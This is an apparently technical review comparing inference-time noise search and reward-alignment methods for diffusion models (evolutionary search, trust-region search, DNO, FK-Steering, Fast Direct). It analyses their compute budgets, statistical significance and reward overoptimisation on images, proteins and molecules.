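1. Evaluation: generate an image from each array and score it.
2. Selection: choose parents, favouring arrays with high scores.
3. Crossover: build each child by copying every number from one of two parents at random.
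4. Mutation: add a little random noise to the children.

SNES and PGPE are evolution strategies. Instead of a population, they keep a normal distribution over noise arrays, with a mean μ and a spread σ. At each step they draw P arrays, score the resulting images and shift the distribution towards the arrays that scored well. For the mean, the direction is:

∇_μ E[R(F(z))] = E[ R(F(z)) · (z − μ) / σ² ]

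This is the estimator DDPO-SF uses, applied to the distribution of the starting noise instead of the generator's weights. With 16 draws, the estimate can only combine 16 directions in a 16,384-dimensional space, so slow early progress is expected.

### Why the noise must stay near a shell

The squared length of a Gaussian noise array with d entries is the sum of d squares, each averaging 1, so the length is close to √d. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, d is 16,384 and √d is 128. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7, so nearly all random draws have a length between 126 and 130. The all-zero array has the highest probability density, but there is so little volume around it that a sampler practically never lands there. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* that the network was trained only on typical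 noise and can make large errors on anything else.

Crossover keeps an array near the shell, because a child that takes half its numbers from each parent has a squared length close to the average of theirs. Averaging the two parents' numbers would not work, because the mean of two independent arrays has a length of only about 90. Mutation is riskier because it adds noise that lengthens the array. Jajal and colleagues keep this noise small, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, which increases the length from 128 to 128.6. If every generation added that much noise to every number and nothing corrected the length, the length would reach 137 after 15 steps and 157 after 50.

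Evolution strategies need careful initialisation. A distribution centred on zero with a spread of 1 initially produces ordinary noise, but after a few updates its draws can leave the shell, and Jajal and colleagues saw image quality collapse. They instead centred the distribution on one random draw and gave it a small spread. They also tested searching over rotations of a fixed noise array, which is safer because rotations cannot change the array's length. With CoSyNE, this scored slightly lower on ImageReward, 1.53 compared with 1.61.

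Noise of the right length doesn't guarantee a good image. An array of 16,384 ones also has length 128, but it looks nothing like random noise. Tang and colleagues therefore also check the means and correlations of the array's numbers, and penalise noise that fails these checks. *MIRA* (2025) argues that even this kind of constraint is not enough, because two arrays can be close in noise space without the resulting images being close under the model's distribution. The paper proposes constraining the images instead.

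### Fifteen steps on DrawBench

The main experiment uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 200 prompts of DrawBench. Each search runs for 15 steps with a population of 16, except that Jajal and colleagues ran DNO (direct noise optimisation, the gradient method of Tang and colleagues) with a population of 1. Best-of-N generates 15 × 16 = 240 images. The image counts below follow from these settings, except for CoSyNE, which generates 24 candidates per step with a population of 16.

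| Method | Images per step | Total images | Best ImageReward | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 16 | 240 | 1.41 | 0.38 |
| Zero-order search | 16 | 240 | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| CoSyNE | 24 | 360 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| SNES | 16 | 240 | 1.39 | 0.79 |
| PGPE | 16 | 240 | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| DNO | 1 | 15 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Only one of the three evolutionary algorithms beats best-of-N on the best image. PGPE does worse, and the difference between SNES and best-of-N is not statistically significant.

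The last column makes best-of-N look far worse than it is, because its population average would stay near 0.38 however many images it drew. (The main results call these values means, while an appendix labels them medians.) A best-of-N user who wants 16 good images would keep the best 16 of the 240. If the rewards for each prompt are roughly normal, those 16 would average about 1.1, which is higher than zero-order search's 0.97 but well below CoSyNE's 1.38.

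The 16 images would also be more varied. Jajal and colleagues show sets of CoSyNE's images that quickly become alike, and describe this as a consistent problem with genetic algorithms. Most users would find 16 different images more useful than 16 near-copies of one good image.

CoSyNE's lead on the best image is more robust. CoSyNE used 360 reward queries, 50% more than best-of-N, but by the same normal approximation, 360 images would raise best-of-N's score only from 1.41 to about 1.46, leaving three quarters of the lead. To match CoSyNE's 1.61, best-of-N would need roughly 1,500 images, about four times as many as CoSyNE used.

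Evolution strategies did better in a later experiment than the SNES and PGPE results suggest. Schweiger and colleagues gave several methods 400 reward calls each on DrawBench, also with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A simplified version of CMA-ES, an established evolution strategy, scored 1.56 on ImageReward, compared with 1.50 for zero-order search and 1.44 for random search. They list a starting mean of zero and a step size of 0.2, which, taken literally, puts the first candidates at a length of about 26, far inside the shell. The search was optimising ImageReward itself, so the score can't rule out a loss of quality elsewhere.

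### What a step of DNO involves

DNO starts from one random draw of noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the reward. Like DRaFT, it uses backpropagation to find the direction of each adjustment. Tang and colleagues use a sampler that adds fresh noise at every sampling step, and they optimise that noise too, which gives the search about 50 times as many numbers to adjust.

In the DrawBench comparison, over 15 optimisation steps, DNO generated 15 images per prompt and CoSyNE generated 360. A DNO step takes more computation per image because it needs a backward pass and repeats the forward computation to save memory. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, one DNO step on an image with 50 denoising steps is equivalent to about 200 forward passes. One CoSyNE step generates 24 images, which takes 24 × 50 = 1,200 forward passes. Over 15 steps, DNO therefore uses the equivalent of about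 3,000 forward passes per prompt, and CoSyNE uses 18,000.

The speed claims use a different setup from the score comparison, as DNO's low score comes from runs with one image per step and its long running time from runs with many. Jajal and colleagues report that their method is 72 to 80% faster than gradient-based methods and needs 55 to 76% less GPU memory. In the timing comparison, both kinds of method produce the same number of aligned images. Under those conditions DNO is slow, and it ran out of memory at 16 images on an 80 GB GPU. For a single image, DNO needs less than 15 GB.

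DNO may also not have been working properly. It reached a CLIP score of 26.2, while the typical image from the unchanged model scored 32.9. DNO starts from an ordinary draw and tries to increase the reward, so it should not finish so far below ordinary draws. Unsuitable settings may be to blame, so these results are weak evidence of how good DNO can be.

### Fifty steps and equal running time

Jajal and colleagues used a second dataset, Open Image Preferences, for their comparison at equal running time. After 50 steps with P = 16, CoSyNE scored 1.78 on ImageReward, higher than the long-run scores of SVDD (1.72) and zero-order search (1.66). The 3% lead over SVDD is apparently the lower end of the range in their headline claim.

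When they reduced CoSyNE's population to 10, so that it generated about 16 candidates per step like zero-order search, its score fell to 1.57. CoSyNE therefore wins at equal running time and loses to zero-order search at equal candidates per step:

| Method | Candidates per step | Images in 50 steps | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSyNE, P = 16 | 24 | 1,200 | 1.78 |
| CoSyNE, P = 10 | about 16 | about 800 | 1.57 |
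| Zero-order search | 16 | 800 | 1.66 |

However, shrinking the population to equalise the number of images puts evolutionary search at a disadvantage, because crossover can only recombine numbers already in the population, and a smaller population runs out of variety sooner. The alternative is to keep P = 16 and stop earlier. On the same dataset, CoSyNE with P = 16 reached 1.69 after 15 steps, which used 360 images. If the two sets of results are comparable, it needed less than half as many images as zero-order search to reach a slightly higher score. With 800 images, or about 33 steps, it should score between 1.69 and 1.78.

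CoSyNE also has the advantage when the methods are compared by running time, though a smaller one than the step counts suggest. Jajal and colleagues separately measured running time and found that an evolutionary step takes 1.1 to 1.6 times as long as a step of random or zero-order search. The upper end is close to the ratio of 1.5 expected from using 24 candidates instead of 16. Even if zero-order search ran for 80 steps instead of 50, its score would probably rise only to about 1.71, judging by how slowly it improved between 15 and 50 steps.

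### A best-of-N score that should not fall

The results for best-of-N are inconsistent. On Open Image Preferences, it scored 1.49 with N = 240 in the comparison across models, but 1.37 with N = 2,500 in the equal-runtime comparison. With the same prompts and settings, the expected maximum cannot fall as N grows, and a drop of 0.12 averaged over many prompts is unlikely to be due to chance.

The score should have risen. The typical image in the first comparison scored 0.59, so the normal approximation gives about 1.7 for N = 2,500. The true value might be somewhat lower because ImageReward rarely exceeds 2, but it should not be below 1.49.

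Different prompts could explain the drop, since the experimental setup mentions a subset of 60 prompts for some experiments, and only one of the two comparisons may have used it. But harder prompts should have lowered the other methods' scores too, and zero-order search scored almost the same in the cross-model comparison (1.54) as in the short runs of the equal-runtime comparison (1.53). A different sampler setting for best-of-N or an error in the results could also explain the drop. Neither the setup nor the appendix has enough detail to identify the cause.

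CoSyNE's score of 1.78 is 30% higher than the reported best-of-N score of 1.37, but it would be about 5% higher than the expected score of 1.7. At 1.7, best-of-N would also rank above zero-order search and close to SVDD. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the equal-runtime comparison is poor evidence that evolutionary search is much better than drawing more images.

### Short runs and long runs

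Over 50 steps, CoSyNE had the highest score at every step count, but most of its improvement came early. The spread of rewards in its population was large at first and then collapsed, leaving little difference between candidates for selection to act on. Stronger selection pressure caused this collapse sooner. SNES kept a moderate spread throughout and continued to improve, but overtook zero-order search only after more than 15 steps. Jajal and colleagues recommend genetic algorithms for short runs and evolution strategies when more time is available.

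Gradient methods need even more steps. According to Jajal and colleagues, DNO needs more than 100 steps, while evolutionary search achieves better results in about 50. But by the estimate above, 100 DNO steps take as much network computation as 17 CoSyNE steps. DNO could therefore need fairly little computation, though a GPU processes a batch of candidates more efficiently than a single image.

Tang and colleagues measured DNO by time instead, also on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ran best-of-N for ten minutes, enough for about 300 images at 2 seconds each. In the table below, the estimates for shorter best-of-N runs assume normally distributed rewards.

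| Method and time per image | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| DNO, 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| Best-of-N, 1 minute (estimate) | 6.2 | 0.292 | 21.8 |
| DNO, 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| Best-of-N, 3 minutes (estimate) | 6.4 | 0.295 | 22.0 |
| DNO, 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| Best-of-N, 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |

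On all three rewards, best-of-N is ahead after one minute, but DNO is ahead after three. Best-of-N gains less and less from each additional image, while DNO's improvement speeds up over this range. A one-minute comparison would therefore give the wrong ranking for anyone willing to wait three minutes.

The crossover also depends on the generator's settings. With 20 denoising steps instead of 50, DNO reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 in one minute, higher than best-of-N's score after ten minutes with 50 steps. Using 20 steps would also let best-of-N generate 75 images in a minute instead of 30, but by the same approximation, this would raise its score only from about 6.2 to 6.3.

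Jajal and colleagues concede that, given enough time, white-box methods that use gradients will align images better than theirs. They consider black-box search better suited to applications with limited resources, such as image generation on a phone, than to drug discovery, where users have large budgets.

The drug discovery example is debatable, since rewards there often come from simulations that provide no gradient. Even then, a white-box method can use the generator's gradient. Tang and colleagues tested a hybrid that estimates the reward's gradient from the scores of slightly altered images and backpropagates it through the generator exactly. They tested it on JPEG size and on the aesthetic score, which they treated as if it had no gradient. When all methods spent equal time on estimation, the hybrid improved much faster than a method that estimated the whole gradient from scores. Access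 to the generator can therefore help even when the reward is a black box, but every estimate takes extra reward queries, which would take a long time with a slow simulation.

### Other generators and fine-tuned models

CoSyNE's advantage over best-of-N is smaller with some generators. On Open Image Preferences, its lead on ImageReward is 0.20 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.10 with Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.02 with a version of PixArt-α that needs only a few denoising steps. The newer models start closer to ImageReward's practical ceiling of about 2, so they have less to gain. This can't fully explain the differences, because the lead on the CLIP score is 1.6 with both Stable Diffusion models and only 0.4 with PixArt-α.

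Jajal and colleagues suspect that some noise spaces are harder to search than others. A small number of denoising steps doesn't seem to be enough to make the search fail, since the CMA-ES variant that Schweiger and colleagues tested beat random search by 0.13 on the 8-step SDXL-Lightning.

Search can also start from a fine-tuned model. Jajal and colleagues tried this with Diffusion-DPO, which trains a generator on a fixed set of human preferences between images, without reward queries. Searching for better noise raised the fine-tuned model's scores further. Ma and colleagues found the same with a fine-tuned SDXL.

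Fine-tuning may not help someone who plans to search anyway, because best-of-N benefits from a wide spread of rewards, which fine-tuning can reduce. On DrawBench, the best-of-N results imply a standard deviation of about 0.37 per prompt. If fine-tuning raised the mean reward by 0.2 but cut the standard deviation to 0.27, the best of 240 images would score about 0.08 lower on average than without fine-tuning. Testing for this requires scoring the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without search, at the same search budget.

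## Equal network passes but unequal reward queries: trust-region search

Schweiger and colleagues gave each search method about 20,000 network passes per prompt in their DrawBench experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method, trust-region search (TRS), made 400 reward queries, while two competing methods that also score unfinished images made 2,400. The extra 2,000 queries took less than half a minute with ImageReward, but would take more than five hours with a reward that takes ten seconds per query.

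### How trust-region search works

TRS chooses only the starting noise, so it is strictly black-box. It searches small regions around the best noise found so far and resizes them according to the results. The idea comes from Bayesian optimisation, which usually fits a statistical model to predict the scores of untested points. Schweiger and colleagues left the model out because it contributed little. Scores vary too irregularly across the noise space to predict from a few hundred images.

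With 400 images per prompt in batches of 20, a search runs as follows:

1. Warm-up: spend 20% of the budget on 80 random noise arrays, and score their images.
2. Make the best k arrays the centres of k trust regions (15 in the image experiments). Each region is a hypercube with side length ℓ = 0.8, so a candidate's numbers can differ from the centre's by at most 0.4.
3. Propose 20 candidates. For each one, draw a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9, and change each number in the centre's array with probability p.
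4. Generate and score the 20 images.
5. Multiply a region's side length by 1.5 after three successes in a row, and divide it by 1.5 after three failures. A success is a candidate that beats the region's best score.
6. Move the centres to the best k arrays found so far in any region, and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

Step 6 shifts the search from exploring many regions to refining the few that work. The random mask in step 3 protects image quality. Images become visibly noisy at side lengths above about 1.6 when most of the numbers change, but stay coherent up to 6.4 when only 5% change. TRS therefore allows large regions only with a low p.

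Zero-order search is nearly a special case of TRS, with one warm-up batch, one region, no mask and a fixed step size. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, zero-order search scores 1.50 on ImageReward, a version of TRS that never resizes its regions scores 1.60, and full TRS scores 1.62. Resizing accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.12 lead. The rest comes from the longer warm-up, the extra regions, the mask and the larger steps.

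### DrawBench at 20,000 passes

The table shows the mean best ImageReward per prompt. The last two columns are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL-Lightning | Reward queries | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.44 | 1.54 | 400 | 208 |
| Zero-order search | 1.50 | 1.59 | 400 | 215 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 1.56 | 1.67 | 400 | 227 |
| TRS | 1.62 | 1.66 | 400 | 227 |
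| FK-Steering | 1.48 | 1.55 | 2,400 | 234 |
| DAS | 1.51 | 1.61 | 2,400 | 379 |
| Tree search (DTS*) | 1.59 | 1.62 | 503 | 925 |
| Fast Direct | 1.35 | 1.50 | 420 | 232 |

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces FK-Steering, which denoises a group of images side by side and pauses at set points to score a rough guess at each final picture. It then redraws the group at random, tending to copy promising images and drop poor ones. The copies then diverge because the sampler adds fresh noise. In the main setting, an image's chance of being copied is proportional to exp(10 × its highest score so far), so a lead of 0.1 on ImageReward makes it 2.7 times as likely to be copied. The 2,400 queries score 400 images six times each.

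Singhal and colleagues designed FK-Steering for much smaller groups. With four images, 100 denoising steps and five scoring points, it raised the ImageReward of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.19 to 0.90, while best-of-4 reached 0.74. If rewards are roughly normal, best-of-N would need about seven images to reach 0.90. That would take 700 passes and 7 queries, compared with 400 passes and 20 queries for FK-Steering. FK-Steering therefore takes less time overall if a query takes less time than about 23 passes, as an ImageReward query easily does. In the much larger groups on DrawBench, it beats random search by only 0.04.

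DAS combines this kind of resampling with gradients of the reward, so it isn't a black-box method even in the looser sense. It also used 77 GB of memory, but Schweiger and colleagues say they ran their timings on a 40 GB GPU. DAS therefore presumably ran on different hardware, and its time of 379 seconds may not be comparable with the others.

DTS*, the search version of the method in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), builds a tree whose root is pure noise and whose leaves are finished images. Each round has four stages:

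1. Selection: follow the branches with the highest estimated value, plus a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried.
2. Expansion: add a new branch at a partly denoised array.
3. Rollout: denoise from there to a finished image.
4. Backup: score the image and update the estimated value of every array on its path.

Because many images share their early steps, 20,000 passes yielded 503 images, or about 40 passes per image. DTS* scores only finished images, so its value estimates don't depend on rough guesses from noisy arrays.

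The tree search's running time of 925 seconds probably reflects the implementation more than the algorithm. Generating a single image takes 2.5 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per pass, so 20,000 passes one at a time would take about 1,000 seconds. The tree search therefore seems to have run with almost no batching. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* describes a version that groups all arrays at the same noise level into one pass, but acknowledges that tree search is harder to run in parallel than FK-Steering.

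Full CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, adapts how widely it searches in every direction of the noise space. The diagonal version adapts only one spread per number in the noise array, because a full covariance matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries for SDXL-Lightning. On that model, diagonal CMA-ES beats TRS by 1.67 to 1.66 on ImageReward and 0.344 to 0.340 on HPSv2. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRS leads by 1.62 to 1.56 on ImageReward and 0.322 to 0.319 on HPSv2. The image results therefore support only the claim that each method wins on one of the two generators. Schweiger and colleagues claim more, describing TRS as consistently better than all baselines and writing on their project page that it "consistently scores highest".

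### The price of a reward query

FK-Steering took 26 seconds longer than random search and made 2,000 more queries, or about 0.013 seconds per extra query. This figure is rough because it includes the time spent decoding the unfinished images and any other overhead. Runtimes can differ even without extra queries, as TRS took 18 seconds longer than random search with no additional queries. With a reward this fast, a sixfold difference in queries has little effect on runtime.

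The next table shows the estimated total time per prompt for slower rewards if each method's other computation stays fixed and queries run one after another.

| Time per query | TRS | FK-Steering | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 seconds (ImageReward) | 3.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 second | 10 minutes | 43 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 1.2 hours | 6.7 hours | 1.7 hours |

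As queries take longer, FK-Steering goes from matching TRS's speed to being almost six times slower. Tree search goes from four times slower than TRS to only 1.4 times slower, because it makes few extra queries. It becomes faster than FK-Steering once a query takes about 0.4 seconds. Running many queries in parallel would shorten all these times, but all 2,400 simulations would still have to be run.

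### Proteins: a reward larger than the generator

The protein experiments use a reward called designability, which estimates whether some amino acid sequence would fold into the generated shape. Proteina, a flow-matching model with about 60 million parameters, generates a protein backbone in 400 steps. ProteinMPNN then proposes a sequence for that backbone, and ESMFold, with about 3 billion parameters, predicts how the sequence would fold. The reward is exp(−d), where d is the typical distance in ångströms between the predicted and generated structures. A perfect match scores 1, and the usual threshold of 2 Å corresponds to a reward of 0.135.

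Multiplying parameters by passes gives a rough comparison of the computation needed for generating and folding. Generating a backbone comes to 400 × 60 million = 24 billion, and folding one sequence comes to 3 billion, an eighth as much. But the standard test folds eight sequences per backbone and keeps the best result, so scoring takes about as much computation as generating. Schweiger and colleagues folded only one sequence to save computation. Scoring each backbone at six points with the standard test would take six times as much computation as generating it, and a budget of network passes would not include any of that scoring.

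The protein experiments included only black-box methods. FK-Steering and similar methods were excluded because they need either a way to judge unfinished structures, which is unavailable for this task, or too many expensive queries. Each search used 64,000 network passes, or 160 backbones. In the table, the cluster ratio is the number of distinct structural clusters divided by the number of designable proteins, so higher values mean more variety. Similarity compares each protein with its closest match in a database of known structures, so lower values mean more novelty.

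| Method | Designability, 50 residues | Cluster ratio | Similarity | Designability, 100 residues | Cluster ratio | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Random search | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Zero-order search | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
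| TRS | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.86 |

TRS has the highest reward at both lengths, but at 100 residues its lead over CMA-ES is only 0.01. Its cluster ratio of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for CMA-ES, is a better reason to prefer it. Zero-order search produces still more variety, but with somewhat lower reward. The unsearched model's ratio of 0.71 is hard to compare with the others because it covers only designable proteins, and that model produces few of them.

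A different sampler can provide much of the benefit of the search. Proteina can also add random noise during generation, which makes its structures more designable but less varied. With 50 residues, random search with this sampler scored 0.66, about the same as TRS with the deterministic one (0.65). However, 68% of its proteins fell into a single cluster, compared with 18% for TRS. When TRS used the random sampler too, it also scored 0.66, no better than random search. Schweiger and colleagues suggest that noise added over 400 steps eventually overrides the effect of the starting noise.

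### Molecules: reward and stability

In the molecule experiments, the target is a set of three or six chemical properties, such as polarisability and dipole moment, and the loss is the average distance from the target values. The generator, EquiFM, needs only 291 noise numbers per molecule. OC-Flow is a gradient method that steers generation by backpropagating through it.

| Method | Loss, 3 properties | Loss, 6 properties | Stable molecules |
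|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.21 | 1.15 | 88.3% |
| OC-Flow | 0.83 | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Random search | 0.47 | 0.62 | 84.2% |
| Zero-order search | 0.43 | 0.59 | 84.4% |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 0.47 | 0.61 | 84.5% |
| TRS, fixed region size | 0.42 | 0.55 | 86.5% |
| TRS | 0.39 | 0.55 | 85.7% |

A molecule counts as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds. TRS reaches the lowest loss with only a small drop in stability, and 85.6% of its molecules are valid and unique, compared with 88.3% without search. OC-Flow loses 20 percentage points of stability and still misses the targets by far more than random search does. Schweiger and colleagues suspect that the gradients for different properties point in conflicting directions.

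The differences in stability among the black-box methods are too small to rank them. With 200 molecules, a rate of 85% would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, more than the gap between TRS and random search. OC-Flow's drop in stability is much too large to be due to chance.

### Is 1.62 better than 1.60?

The standard error shows how much an average would typically vary with a different sample of prompts:

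standard error = standard deviation across prompts / √(number of prompts)

In their evolutionary study, Jajal and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.417 for CoSyNE's best ImageReward, with the same 200 prompts and generator. If TRS has a similar spread, the standard error of its average is 0.417 / √200 ≈ 0.03. The standard error of the difference between two independent averages is √2 times as large, or about 0.042.

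By this measure, the 0.02 lead of full TRS over the version with fixed regions is half a standard error, and its 0.03 lead over tree search could also easily be due to chance. Its 0.06 lead over CMA-ES is about 1.4 standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually require. Only large gaps, such as the 0.18 between TRS and random search, are clearly bigger than chance would explain.

But the averages aren't independent, because every method worked on the same prompts. Much of the spread comes from the prompts themselves. In the experiments of Jajal and colleagues, random search scored −0.57 on its worst prompt and 1.99 on its best. A hard prompt lowers both methods' scores, so it need not affect the difference between them. A paired comparison takes advantage of this:

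1. For each prompt, subtract one method's score from the other's.
2. Average the 200 differences. This gives the same gap as before.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by √200 to get the standard error of the gap.

The variance of the differences is s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B, where s_A and s_B are the two methods' standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between their scores. If both standard deviations are 0.417 and ρ is 0.9, the standard error falls from 0.042 to 0.013. The lead over CMA-ES would then be more than four standard errors, but the lead over fixed regions would be only 1.5. For that lead to reach two standard errors, the correlation would have to be at least 0.94. Without the scores for each prompt, the benefit of resizing the regions remains unproven on this benchmark.

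Schweiger and colleagues report an average random-search score of 1.44 in the main comparison and 1.43 in a later experiment with the same setup. If these are separate runs, chance alone changed the average by half the gap in question.

Jajal and colleagues ran a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then compares the total ranks of the positive and negative differences, so a few extreme prompts can't decide the result. However, they tested each method only against random search. A significant result for CoSyNE shows that it beats random search, but not whether it beats zero-order search.

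### Fast Direct: few queries, many passes

Fast Direct has the lowest score in the DrawBench table, 1.35, although its developers present it as unusually query-efficient. The score and the claim can both be right because they use different units and baselines.

*Fast Direct* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method for steering a generator towards a known target image. The method generates an image, subtracts it from the target, and adds a small multiple of the difference to the starting noise and the noise of every later step. It then rescales each noise array to its original length and generates again. This works even when the target is very noisy.

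With a black-box reward there is no known target, so Fast Direct has to invent one. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an image's score from the scores of similar images, and moves the current image a little in the direction that the model expects to be better. In round i, it refines a fresh batch i times using only the model's predictions, and queries the real reward once at the end. For N rounds with a batch size of B:

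reward queries = B × N

images generated = B × N(N + 1) / 2

Tan and colleagues used 50 rounds of 32 queries each, which gives 1,600 queries but 40,800 images. They tested SDXL-Lightning on 12 prompts that it handles badly, such as "Seven red apples arranged in a circle". The reward was a rating from 1 to 5 by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a paid service, so using fewer queries saves money. Fast Direct came close to the full score on all 12 prompts within 50 rounds.

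The Fast Direct paper also reports a fixed-target comparison on three of the prompts. Each rival method ran for 200 rounds, and the paper counts how many rounds Fast Direct needed to beat its result. Fast Direct needed an average of 20 rounds against DDPO and 23 against DPOK, or 10 and 8.7 times fewer. Against D3PO, which fine-tunes on pairwise preferences, the paper reports an average of 30 rounds, or 6.7 times fewer. But 30 is the sum of the three results (10, 4 and 16). Their average is 10, which is 20 times fewer. The lower end of the paper's claim of "6× up to 10×" for images therefore understates the result.

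Fast Direct's advantage largely disappears when one counts generated images. Fast Direct generates 210 batches in 20 rounds, while DDPO generates 200 batches in 200 rounds. DDPO also has to train on its images, so it uses more computation, but far less than ten times as much. A 50-round run of Fast Direct took about 6.4 hours for 32 images.

Schweiger and colleagues fixed the number of passes, which left Fast Direct with six rounds of 20. By the formula above, that means 420 images but only 120 queries. Their table lists 420 queries, so they seem to have counted every generated image as a query. For random search with only 120 queries, the normal approximation gives a score between 1.2 and 1.3, depending on the assumed spread of rewards. Fast Direct's 1.35 would then be slightly better at equal queries, although it is clearly worse at equal passes.

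This doesn't make Fast Direct the best choice for slow rewards. Tan and colleagues compared it with three fine-tuning methods and DNO, but not with best-of-N, which is much easier to run and often hard to beat. Fine-tuning methods are weak baselines at this scale. DDPO had 32 images per round instead of its usual 256, so even 200 rounds came to 6,400 queries, compared with 50,000 in the original DDPO aesthetic experiment. Someone would have to run TRS and random search with 120 queries each to settle the question.

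Fast Direct can also reuse a trained model on new prompts, an advantage that doesn't appear when every prompt is searched separately. Tan and colleagues trained one Gaussian process on 45 animal prompts, froze it, and used it to improve images of 16 new animals without further queries. TRS starts over with each prompt, so its query count grows with the number of prompts.

### Who tunes the baseline, and for what budget

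Schweiger and colleagues tuned TRS on DrawBench, the benchmark they later used for the comparison. They chose the re-centring rule using all 200 prompts, and tested region sizes, masks and warm-up lengths on 55 of them. Twelve combinations of region size and mask scored between 1.62 and 1.69 on ImageReward. This range is slightly larger than TRS's lead over CMA-ES on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though with 55 prompts some of the variation must be chance. The chosen combination was not the highest-scoring one, and TRS kept nearly the same settings for molecules and proteins, so overfitting to DrawBench can't explain all of TRS's success.

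CMA-ES used an initial step size of 0.2 in all three domains. On molecules, with three target properties, it did no better than random search, which Schweiger and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to tuning. If they are right, more tuning might have helped it on images too. Starting from a mean of zero probably did not hurt it, because Schweiger and colleagues rescale every candidate to the normal length, so the first batch is effectively ordinary random noise.

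The budgets for FK-Steering and Fast Direct were unusual. Singhal and colleagues tuned FK-Steering for groups of four images, but the DrawBench comparison used a hundred times as many. Fast Direct ran for 6 rounds instead of 50, so its Gaussian process had at most 100 scored images to learn from before the last round. Its step size was probably adequate, since Tan and colleagues found steady improvement at every value from 20 to 320 on at least one prompt. Zero-order search used a fixed step of 0.1, less than half the typical step in TRS's starting regions, and a larger step might have narrowed the gap.

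## Comparing methods at the same reward: what the score leaves out

If the reward is higher for smaller JPEG files, as in the evolutionary search by Jajal and colleagues, the ideal image for every prompt is a square of one flat colour, because it compresses to almost nothing. The reward does not penalise removing the subject of the picture along with the detail, so a table of file sizes would show each step towards a blank image as an improvement.

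Reward overoptimisation occurs when the score rises but quality doesn't, and it can happen even when the reward function isn't faulty. File size, for example, can be measured exactly but leaves out most of what a user wants. Learned rewards such as ImageReward also misjudge some images, and an optimiser tends to find those. Giving every method the same budget doesn't reveal either problem.

### What a held-out reward can detect

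The usual check is a held-out reward, which researchers use only for evaluation. The optimiser has had no chance to exploit its errors, so if the optimised reward rises while the held-out one falls, the images have probably got worse in some respect. It is less clear what to conclude when both rise. Suppose that each reward is the sum of true quality q, an error s that both reward functions share, and an error of its own:

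optimised reward = q + s + e₁

held-out reward = q + s + e₂

Optimisation can raise quality (q), the error shared by both rewards (s) and the error specific to the optimised reward (e₁). If these components are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 2, 1 and 1, then selecting images that score one point higher on the optimised reward raises quality by 0.5 and each error by 0.25. The held-out reward rises by 0.75, of which 0.5 comes from quality and 0.25 from shared error. Once quality stops improving, both rewards can keep rising because s increases.

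Reward models can share errors because they have similar origins. HPSv2 and PickScore both fine-tune an OpenCLIP-H encoder on people's choices between images from the same era of generators. ImageReward builds on a different image–text model, BLIP, so it is probably a somewhat more independent check on either of them.

*HPSv3++* (2026) contains an example of held-out rewards that disagree. It reports a run in which Flow-GRPO trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2:

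| Held-out score | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.302 | 0.329 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.00 | 6.16 | 6.51 |
| CLIP score | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.263 |
| GenEval | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.825 |

The last checkpoint has the run's best HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but its worst GenEval score. Based on GenEval, training should have stopped at step 200. HPSv2 is the metric most similar to the optimised reward, so its rise is weak evidence that the images improved.

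### Learning faster and failing sooner

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to compare methods by their overoptimisation. It introduces TDPO, a variant of DDPO that gives every denoising step its own reward. A small network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the unfinished image, and the step's reward is the actual final reward minus this prediction. TDPO also updates the weights after each denoising step, making 100 updates per epoch of 256 images, instead of combining all 50 steps into a few large updates.

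Zhang and colleagues measured sample efficiency as reward per query, and TDPO beat DDPO on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The standard DDPO code makes 2 updates per epoch, so they also ran DDPO with 100, which raises the updates per 1,000 queries from about 8 to about 390. Both versions use the same number of reward queries and training passes, but the 100-update version divides the passes into smaller batches. It also uses a third of the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of updates.

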